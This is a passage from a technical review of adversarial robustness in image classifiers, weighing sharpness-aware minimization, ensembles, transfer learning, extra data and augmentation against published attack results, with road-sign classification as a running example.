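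The robustness gain from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) persists under a stronger attack. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Accuracy under attack was 31.7% with standard training, 51.8% with SAM and 84.8% with adversarial training. SAM's gain was 20 points, compared with 17 under PGD with the same budget, whereas gains that come from masked gradients usually shrink when the attack improves. SAM also raised accuracy from 10.0% to 14.3% under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels and uses no gradients.

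Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain for SAM in their introduction, from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100. The 3.4% is for a network trained with Adam, one of two common training algorithms they tested. The other, stochastic gradient descent, gave 11.4%, so SAM's gain over the better ordinary network was 14 points instead of 22. The choice of algorithm made an 8-point difference, though few developers would make that choice with attackers in mind.

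The size of the gain also varied between networks. SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 39.6% to 42.0% on a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, and from 21.3% to 24.2% on a vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 2.5% to about 10%, while adversarial training reached 28% to 33%. A developer therefore cannot assume that the 20-point gain in one experiment will hold for another classifier.

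Both groups suggest using SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy is the priority. They point out that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and, with ten-step attacks, adds about ten times the total computation of standard training. The objection about computation is fair, but the loss of accuracy depends on how strong the training attacks are, and the first group's own results show that it can be small. Their mildest adversarial training, with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255, gave 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for standard training and 94.7% for SAM. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255, this adversarially trained network kept 61.7% accuracy, four times as much as the network trained with SAM.

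The choice between SAM and adversarial training is harder on CIFAR-100. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the same mild adversarial training gave 74.3% clean accuracy, about 4 points less than SAM, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.9%, compared with 25.4% for SAM. A developer who cannot give up those 4 points has a good reason to prefer SAM to standard training, but one who has to resist deliberate attacks would lose more than half of the robust accuracy that adversarial training provides by choosing SAM instead.

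## Experiments on ensembles, transfer learning and more data

An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than its members because the members err on different pictures. Suppose five classifiers each misread 10% of road signs and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only if at least three of them err on the same sign, which has a probability of

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.0086 .$$

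The vote therefore misreads fewer than 1% of signs.

The errors of real networks are far from independent. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks of the same type on CIFAR-10, with error rates of 8.30%, 8.52% and 8.67%. If their errors had been independent, two or more networks would have been wrong on about 2% of images, so a majority vote would have been wrong on at most about 2%. Averaging their predicted probabilities gave an error rate of 6.78%. Averaging differs slightly from voting, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The networks were trained on the same data, and their errors mostly fell on the same images.

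### Why a vote can fail under attack

It matters even more under attack that ensemble members make independent errors, because the attacker looks for a change to the input that makes several members wrong at once. Researchers usually measure transferability as the share of adversarial examples built on one model (the source) that also fool another (the target).

Suppose an attacker has a copy of only one of the five road-sign classifiers and finds a change that makes it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Suppose also that the change has a 50% chance of fooling each of the other four, independently. The attacker needs to fool at least two of those four to get a majority, so the vote would misread the altered sign with probability 11 in 16, or about 69%, compared with an error rate below 1% on ordinary signs.

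An attacker with copies of all five classifiers can search directly for a change that fools three of them. Those three might then give "speed limit" a probability of 0.6 while the other two give it 0.01. The vote is three to two for "speed limit", although two members are almost certain that the sign says "stop". Averaging the probabilities would prevent this error, because the average for "speed limit" is only 0.36. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can keep searching until the three give it 0.9, which raises the average to 0.54. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) reports an example with three classifiers and a handwritten zero. The majority vote failed under two of six attacks, when most members were wrong, and a weighted average failed under FGSM.

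Combining models can still move the decision boundary away from an image. Take K linear classifiers that give the image the same score, with weight vectors of equal length and a cosine of ρ between each pair. Averaging their scores multiplies the ℓ2 margin by

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}} .$$

With five members at right angles to one another (ρ = 0), the margin is 2.2 times as large. With ρ = 0.5, it is only 1.3 times as large, and adding more members cannot raise the factor above 1.4. An ordinary ensemble may therefore give some real protection, but how much depends on how differently its members use the pixels.

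### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several defences with different weaknesses can compensate for one another when combined. It tried three combinations, and attacks designed for each one defeated them all.

The combination most like an ordinary ensemble had one classifier for all ten MNIST digits and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The system was meant to reject an image if the members disagreed too much. He and colleagues searched for a change to the image that lowered the summed loss of all the relevant members. For every image they tried, they found one that made all of these members agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit. The average ℓ2 change was 2.50, about 81% more than a single classifier required. With 21 linear classifiers at right angles to one another, the change would have needed to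 be 4.6 times as large as for a single one.

They also combined three detectors, programs that try to recognise adversarial examples, and rejected a CIFAR-10 image if any detector flagged it. The average change needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but it was still imperceptible, partly because examples built to evade one detector also evaded another in between 18% and 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Examples built against one of the detectors evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time, yet a search aimed at all three still succeeded. Low transferability therefore protects much less against an attacker who knows every component.

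The third combination, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's predictions on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed an average change of 0.945 to fool the classifier on the copy with fewer colours, but only 0.601 to evade the full detector. An image that evades the full detector would normally fool the classifier on that copy too, so their search against that copy alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. If so, comparing the two figures understates how much protection the combination added.

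Detectors and image filters are added after a classifier is trained, so these results are only indirect evidence about ensembles as a training-time method. They do undermine the argument that combining several partly effective measures must produce a strong one.

### Training the members to disagree

Pang and colleagues tried to reduce transferability between the members during training. They wanted the members to agree on the right class but disagree about which wrong class was the next most likely. For each training image, they took each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled them to a vector of length 1 and measured the volume V that these vectors span. They then trained all the members together and rewarded

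$$\alpha\,H(\bar p)+\beta\log V^2 ,$$

where p̄ is the average of the members' predictions and H is its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. With three members and nine wrong classes, the ideal solution gives each member its own three wrong classes to consider.

The method made each member less accurate on clean images, but it reduced the ensemble's error on CIFAR-10 from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%.

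With the entropy reward but no reward for disagreement, the method reached 43.2%, which accounts for about four fifths of the apparent gain. Pang and colleagues show that the entropy reward has an effect similar to label smoothing, which can make a network look robust by misleading the attack. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from masked gradients.

The attack was also too short. Each step was a tenth of the budget ε, so ten steps could change a pixel value by at most ε. But PGD starts at a random point, and a pixel that starts at −ε can only get back to its original value. Even if every step went in the right direction, the attack would on average have used only three quarters of its budget.

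Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same ensemble with larger steps and more of them. Tripling the step size reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it. After a few repetitions, accuracy was 0%.

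This also casts doubt on the figures for ordinary ensembles in the same study. An ensemble of three independently trained members kept 18.5% accuracy under a ten-step attack that started from the original image with a budget of 0.01, and an ensemble of five kept 31.6%. Extra members could plausibly help, since averaging can enlarge the margin. But Pang and colleagues tested both ensembles with the same short attack, and a longer one might remove most of the 13-point difference.

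*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why more disagreement may not be enough. It bounds the expected loss under attack by the ensemble's loss on the attacked training images minus a measure of diversity. More diversity lowers the bound only if the ensemble's loss stays the same, and maximizing diversity may raise that loss.

Two other ways to make members differ did no better. In one, each network learns a different division of the classes into two groups, and the ensemble combines their answers like an error-correcting code. In the original evaluation, this ensemble reached 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure was a sign that the evaluation was flawed, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier could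 do better than guess. An unstable calculation had spoilt the gradients. After Tramèr and colleagues removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at 0.031 fell below 5%.

The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD against the average. This attack ignores the voting rule, but it still cut accuracy to 1.5%.

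### An ensemble inside one network

A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines predictions from several layers of a single network. It feeds the network copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise and colour changes. Its developers reported high robustness without adversarial training. Their claim was more credible than many earlier ones because they had tested the defence with AutoAttack.

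Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found only 60% of these examples. Much of the difficulty came from the rule for combining the layers, which hid the gradient. To build a stronger attack, they targeted a copy of the network that used a plain average instead, then transferred the results to the real network. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

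| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, transferred from the copy with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 50 points, so it can be unreliable when used unmodified on an ensemble that behaves randomly.

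The first version of this audit reported almost no robustness, but its attack had a bug that let changes to the images exceed the permitted budget by up to 20 times, according to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The table uses figures from the corrected version. The note calls the remaining robustness non-trivial, which is fair, since an ordinary network keeps about 0% at this budget. But Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the 11% figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, and a better attack could lower the figure further.

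The note also argues that the changes fooling this ensemble often mislead people too. If a person would also change their answer, the ensemble's new answer is not clearly an error, and the robust accuracy figure is too low. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the changes resemble the wrong class but found that others do not.

These developers designed their ensembles to resist attack, and the results were still poor. A developer who combines models only to improve ordinary accuracy has less reason to expect protection. The weak claim is still plausible because averaging increases the margin, but nobody can give an ensemble partial credit for this without measuring the effect on that ensemble.

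### Ordinary and adversarial pre-training

Ben Braiek and Khomh list transfer learning, alongside adversarial training and randomised smoothing, among strategies for improving robustness. Whether transfer learning helps against attack depends mostly on the pre-training of the source model, the network that developers adapt to the new task. Ordinary pre-training uses unaltered images, whereas adversarial pre-training uses adversarial examples.

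Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network adversarially on small ImageNet images, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, also started from adversarially trained source models but used only unaltered images for the new task. The table compares both papers' CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget. The first three rows come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

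| Source model | Training on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 8/255 | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| None | Adversarial | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | Adversarial | 8/255 | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Standard, last layer only | 5/255 | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | Standard, last layer only | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% |
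| CIFAR-100, ordinary | Standard, last layer only | 8/255 | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Standard, last layer only | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Standard, all layers | 8/255 | 89.07% | 0.61% |

Ordinary pre-training gave practically no protection. Adversarial pre-training helped a lot, whether or not adversarial training followed. The 57.4% figure is somewhat too high, because an attack with 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9% on a tenth of the test images. Even 52.9% is well above the result without pre-training.

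The title of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues could easily mislead someone writing a safety argument, because "robustness" there also covers tolerance of mistakes in the training labels. When the researchers replaced varying shares of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, pre-training cut the average error from 28.7% to 15.9%. But they report that pre-training without adversarial examples does not provide substantial robustness to attack. A developer could cite the paper as evidence that ordinary pre-training helps with bad labels, but not that it helps against altered images.

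Ordinary pre-training can also reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, use standard training before adversarial training and report comparable or better robustness with 8% to 25% less computation. The protection still comes from the adversarial training.

A classifier can easily lose the robustness it inherits from a source model. In the last row of the table, Shafahi and colleagues used standard training to update every layer, with a negligible penalty for departing from the source model's features. Clean accuracy rose to 89.07%, but robust accuracy fell almost to zero. With a much stronger penalty, the classifier kept 17.61% robust accuracy and had 79.35% clean accuracy. A developer who applies standard training to all layers of a robust model therefore cannot cite the source model's robustness as evidence that the finished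 classifier is robust.

Transfer learning loses much of the protection even when the source model's layers are frozen. The classifier built on the robust ImageNet model had 22.66% robust accuracy, while a similar network that Shafahi and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from the start had 53.11%. When the new task had very few images per class, transfer learning from a robust model beat adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy, which could make it useful for rare road signs.

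Some developers might choose a robust source model for its accuracy on clean images rather than for protection against attacks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and standard source models on 12 classification tasks and found that the robust ones consistently matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of the standard ones. Shafahi and colleagues found lower clean accuracy with robust sources, so the advantage may depend on how developers train and adapt the model. A developer who chose a robust source for its accuracy and left most of its layers unchanged could also gain some robustness, but only because someone else had already trained the source adversarially.

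The same experiments include a small example of false robustness. Shafahi and colleagues put extra layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet model and trained them on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under PGD was close to zero with no extra layers and 6.61% with five. They suspected that the gradient was vanishing, because the network fitted its training data perfectly. When they switched to a loss that avoids this problem, accuracy fell to 0.00%.

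### What a public source model gives an attacker

Many developers use source models that anyone can download, which gives an attacker white-box access to part of the finished classifier. Write the classifier as h(Φ(x)), where Φ is the public part that turns an image into features and h is the private part that turns features into a class. The attacker takes a picture x_t of another class and looks for a small change δ that minimises

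$$\big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

If the features match exactly, h gives both pictures the same class, whatever its weights are. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know h or its training pictures. In practice, a close match is enough.

Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a defence that classified CIFAR-10 images from the features of a VGG network. It succeeded on every image at a budget of 8/255 and also evaded the defence's detector. They had full access to the system, but the attack used only the VGG features.

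Training all the layers on the new task makes the attacker's copy less accurate, so the attack then depends on whether adversarial inputs made on that copy transfer to the finished classifier. A developer could measure the remaining risk by attacking the public model and testing the resulting inputs on the finished classifier. Keeping the final weights secret does not justify a black-box threat model if the source model is public. An adversarially trained source model reduces the risk because its features are harder for an attacker to change, but training all its layers can remove that benefit.

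Training on very large collections of pictures and text does not rule out transfer attacks either. Zhang and colleagues note that Ensemble Everything Everywhere used its approach to create adversarial images that transferred to multimodal models such as GPT-4, which accept both pictures and text. This result does not measure the robust accuracy of these models, and it is only weak evidence about newer ones.

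### More training data

Schmidt and colleagues' theory suggests that robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones, so collecting more images might improve robustness. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabeled images, ten times as many as in its training set. They labeled these images using an ordinary classifier trained on the original data, then trained a new network on both sets.

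| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial (a form of TRADES) | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

With adversarial training, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 7 points and clean accuracy by almost 5. Standard training on the same images gave zero robust accuracy, so a developer who collects ten times as many images without also training adversarially should not expect any protection at this perturbation budget.

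Labels on the extra images mattered surprisingly little. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. Robustness mostly requires a network to give the same answer for nearby images, and it can learn this from an image whose label is only a good guess. This is useful for developers of road-sign classifiers who plan to use adversarial training, because a car's camera can collect many more images than people can label.

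The extra pictures have to be relevant. In a simplified mathematical model, Carmon and colleagues found that if only a share α of the extra examples belongs to the task, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If half the pictures from the car's camera showed no sign, the developer would need twice as many pictures of signs, and therefore four times as many pictures in total.

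## Comparisons across many models and attacks seen in practice

Experiments that change one training method at a time show its effect on one or two networks. Another approach is to compare many trained classifiers and check whether those that handle natural or random changes to images better also do better under attack. If they did, good results on foggy images or new photographs would be some evidence that a classifier can resist attacks, even if nobody had tested it against them.

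### New photographs, corruptions and attacks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of corruption, four 100-step PGD attacks, and several sets of unaltered photographs collected differently from ImageNet's own test set.

More accurate classifiers tend to do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from accuracy. They fit a curve β through the results of 78 ordinary models. It predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test set. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

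$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on the standard set and 76% on the new photographs. If ordinary models that score 90% on the standard set usually score 82% on the new photographs, this model's effective robustness is −6 points.

The table gives the correlation between effective robustness on four sets of new photographs and robustness to corruptions or attacks. It covers the models trained with extra data or a method meant to improve robustness.

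| New photographs | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet, with unusual angles and backgrounds | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A model's performance on new photographs is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack. Even the highest correlation with attacks, 0.36, would account for only about 13% of the variation between models. The table does not show how performance on corruptions relates to performance under attack, because each figure compares one of them with performance on new photographs. The two could each correlate weakly with performance on new photographs and still correlate strongly with each other.

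The video sets also allow a harder test of the worst case over natural changes, which counts an error if the model misclassifies any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models exceeded their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other, but they started from lower accuracy. Among versions of ResNet-50, the adversarially trained ones were on average still 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

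### A direct test of ordinary changes against attacks

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) directly compared ordinary image changes with attacks. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet images in five broad classes, such as birds and dogs. They trained one version on clean images only, one on images with ten kinds of ordinary change, and four on adversarial examples. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

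Augmentation raised the average score on the ten ordinary changes from 0.85 to 0.97, but only from 0.00 to 0.01 under white-box PGD. That attack was strong enough to defeat both networks, so it could have hidden a small difference between them.

The transfer attacks are a better test because they were weak enough for protection to show. Laugros and colleagues built these adversarial examples on a different network, and the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0.68 under FGSM and 0.73 under PGD. The augmented network, trained on ten kinds of ordinary change, scored 0.67 and 0.73, so the augmentation gave no protection. The adversarially trained networks all scored at least 0.93.

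Adversarial training left the average score on ordinary changes at about 0.85. Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to adversarial inputs and robustness to ordinary changes are independent, but the average combines large gains and losses that cancel out. Training on PGD examples raised the score from 0.81 to 0.95 for noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for shifted images.

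Whether adversarial training seems to help therefore depends on which image changes a test includes. Laugros and colleagues point out that the corruption test by Hendrycks and Dietterich contains three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotations or covered patches. Adversarial training should look better on that test than on the one Laugros and colleagues use.

### What adversarial training does in bad weather

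Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images if the perturbation budget is small. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 was 74.6% accurate with standard training and 82.7% accurate with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, it was 73.8% accurate, slightly worse than with standard training. A larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. A developer who picks the network that best resists attack may therefore get one that is less accurate on images degraded by conditions such as bad weather.

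The gain nearly disappeared on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, where accuracy rose from 47.5% to 47.7%, or to 48.4% with an ℓ2 budget. Adversarial training worsened results for fog and contrast on CIFAR-10, as did noise augmentation and a gradient penalty. AugMix reached 86.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, beating adversarial training, but AugMix networks have almost no resistance to an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255.

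Kireev and colleagues also explain why adversarial training can prepare a network for corruption better than noise does. Nearly all noisy copies of an image lie at about the same distance from it, so training on them controls the loss at that distance but doesn't guarantee a low loss at smaller distances. A network that they trained only on noise with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that noise level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adversarial training searches for the worst change anywhere within the budget, so it also controls the loss at smaller distances. When half of the training images were clean, noise training's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, above the 83.4% of adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, although the corruption test includes Gaussian noise.

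The formula that Ford and colleagues give for nearly flat boundaries shows why adversarial training can greatly reduce errors in noise even though training on noise helps little against attack. If a network has an error rate of 1% in noise and adversarial training doubles the distance to the nearest error, that rate falls to about two in a million. If training on noise instead halves the error rate, the distance grows by only 11%. The formula does not cover fog or lost contrast, which change a picture very differently from noise.

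### A benchmark of 55 models

More recently, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet models, including newer types of network, on ten sets of unattacked images and under several attacks. The table compares ordinary and adversarial training for four of the networks. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns. Swin-B and ViT-B are transformers, which relate different parts of a picture to one another. The corruption score is 100% minus a network's error on corrupted images relative to that of AlexNet, an older network.

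| Network | Average accuracy on the ten sets, ordinary → adversarial | Corruption score, ordinary → adversarial | AutoAttack at 4/255 after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.1% → 30.2% | 23.3% → 15.3% | 34.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 51.0% → 44.4% | 55.4% → 40.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-B | 46.7% → 42.0% | 45.6% → 39.3% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B | 35.8% → 39.1% | 34.3% → 36.6% | 49.7% |

(The average in the second column includes the corruption score.)

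Adversarial training reduced robustness to natural change and corruption in three of the four networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that ViT was the exception because it has few built-in assumptions about images, so adversarial examples made up for a lack of varied training data. They used only a budget of 4/255 for their own adversarial training, and the results of Kireev and colleagues suggest that a smaller one would have done less harm.

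Liu and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks rely more on broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and less on fine detail. This could explain the earlier results, since noise and blur mostly spoil fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast alter the broad pattern.

The correlation is very different among adversarially trained networks. Across 12 that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation between the corruption score and accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.97. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under AutoAttack even better, with a correlation of 0.99. This is probably because larger and more modern networks do better on all three measures. Adversarial training moved the corruption score and accuracy under AutoAttack in opposite directions for most types of network, so the 0.97 alone doesn't show that work on corruption also protects against attack.

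In networks without adversarial training, the effects of pre-training show that average accuracy on the ten sets is only loosely connected to resistance to attack. Ordinary pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet raised average accuracy from 35.8% to 51.9% for ViT-B and from 46.7% to 53.3% for Swin-B, but it made ViT more resistant to attack and Swin less resistant. MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of pictures, raised ViT-B's average accuracy to 48.1% but reduced its resistance, especially at large attack budgets. MoCo v3, which learns by comparing pictures, barely changed ResNet-50's average accuracy (34.1% to 34.2%) but improved its resistance.

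### Why these correlations are hard to interpret

Trained models differ in size, training data and training recipe all at once, so a correlation across them cannot isolate the effect of one method. The models are also not independent. More than 50 of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested are versions of ResNet-50, so a weakness in that network could affect all of those versions.

Ordinary networks also have almost no robust accuracy at the usual attack budgets, so their scores vary too little for a correlation to be informative. Suppose ten of them have true robust accuracies between 0% and 0.5%, and a tester attacks 1,000 images, as Liu and colleagues did. The sampling error is then about 0.2 points, so the ranking of the ten would depend largely on chance. A correlation near zero would therefore not show that robustness to corruption and robustness to attack are unrelated.

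Smaller budgets can make differences visible again, and Taori and colleagues included an ℓ∞ attack of only 0.5/255. Liu and colleagues instead searched for the smallest budget that caused an error on each image, and plotted accuracy against the budget. These curves can cross. A ResNet-152 that other researchers trained at 16/255 kept 41.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for one trained at 4/255, but the model trained at 16/255 was more accurate at 8/255. Researchers who report a correlation at one budget should therefore check whether it holds at others.

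The choice of models also matters. The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) includes common corruptions as well as attacks, but Liu and colleagues note that it mainly evaluates adversarially trained models under attack. A strong correlation between corruption and attack results among those models would be weak evidence about a classifier trained only with augmentation and dropout.

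### What is known about real attackers

All these comparisons use attacks designed by researchers, most of which need the model's gradients. Real attackers may work differently. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that Apruzzese and colleagues brought together people from industry and universities and summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." They could not identify anyone who had used gradients to build a real attack.

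*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects break-ins in network traffic. It argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowing the model or querying it. One reason it gives is that the measurements such software uses are closely linked, so an attacker cannot change them freely. This limit applies less to images, because someone who uploads a picture can change any pixel.

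There is too little public evidence to determine how often attacks happen. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (Brink, van Stijn and colleagues) reports "scant public knowledge" about which attacks people carry out in practice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) cites two surveys, one of attacks on recommender systems and one on data poisoning, neither of which documents a real case. It does mention one famous incident, in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts, an attack that required no gradients.

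None of this is direct evidence about image classifiers. The road-sign attacks by Eykholt and colleagues were a research demonstration, so they show that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals use them. A lack of reports may also mean that nobody noticed the attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a sample of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models. A company without such staff might easily record a successful attack as an ordinary error.

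Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, and they support this with a calculation. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and the robust model costs no more to train, the two models break even when the accuracy lost by using the robust model equals the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

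The answer changes a lot if attacks cost more, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives

$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

With k = 100, the robust model could lose 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. A high k is plausible for road signs because an attacker can target the most dangerous junction, whereas mud obscures signs regardless of the danger. This calculation addresses whether protection is worth the lost accuracy. If attacks are rare, a developer may reasonably spend less on defences, but a classifier trained with augmentation is still just as easy to fool.

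### Ordinary edits as attacks

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can still crop a picture, blur it, change its colours or cover part of it. Some of these edits closely resemble those used in data augmentation. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that replacing part of a traffic sign image with white pixels may mimic snow. A network that has learnt to classify snowy signs might therefore also classify a sign correctly after someone paints part of it white.

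The best case for training-time methods is an attacker who makes one ordinary edit and cannot check whether it works. The random changes that Laugros and colleagues tested are a fair approximation of this. Their robustness scores were:

| Change | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 |
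| Shift | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Augmentation protects against this attacker. Under a random colour change, the ordinary network loses 28% of its accuracy, while the augmented one loses only 4%. If the threat model in a safety argument includes no attacker more capable than this one, it would be reasonable to give augmentation partial credit for security.

Augmentation would slow down an attacker who can try repeatedly, but not stop them. If each colour change had an independent 28% chance of fooling the ordinary network and a 4% chance of fooling the augmented one, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after two tries against the first and 17 against the second. The 17 is only an illustration. Real tries are not independent, since a network classifies some pictures correctly after every edit and misclassifies others after many. When Engstrom and colleagues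 let an attacker try every rotation and shift on a grid, random augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet by only 3 points.

An attacker can also choose a type of edit that the developer left out of training. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all their ordinary changes except noise, and it scored 0.83 on noisy images, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network and 0.96 for the one trained on noise. Taori and colleagues likewise found that training on one set of corruptions mostly did not help with others.

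Attackers can also use the results of earlier attempts to guide their search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes small random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best and repeats the process. This is the same strategy as a gradient attack, with random choices in place of gradients. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses a similar search on images.

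The effect of covering part of a picture depends heavily on whether the attacker searches for a pattern that fools the classifier. In the experiments by Laugros and colleagues, random squares that hid 5% to 15% of the picture lowered even the ordinary network's accuracy by only 5%. Eykholt and colleagues also covered only part of a sign, but they searched for an effective pattern, and it fooled their classifier in every picture taken in the lab. The figures are not directly comparable because the classifiers were different, but random covering is clearly a poor test of resistance to stickers.

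How much protection augmentation provides therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An online service can count uploads and block an account after ten failures, though the attacker may open more accounts. A car manufacturer has less control, because an attacker can buy the same car, test any number of altered road signs on a private road, and put up only one that works. A developer who relies on limiting attackers to a few tries has to show that the system enforces the limit and that nobody can practise on a copy.
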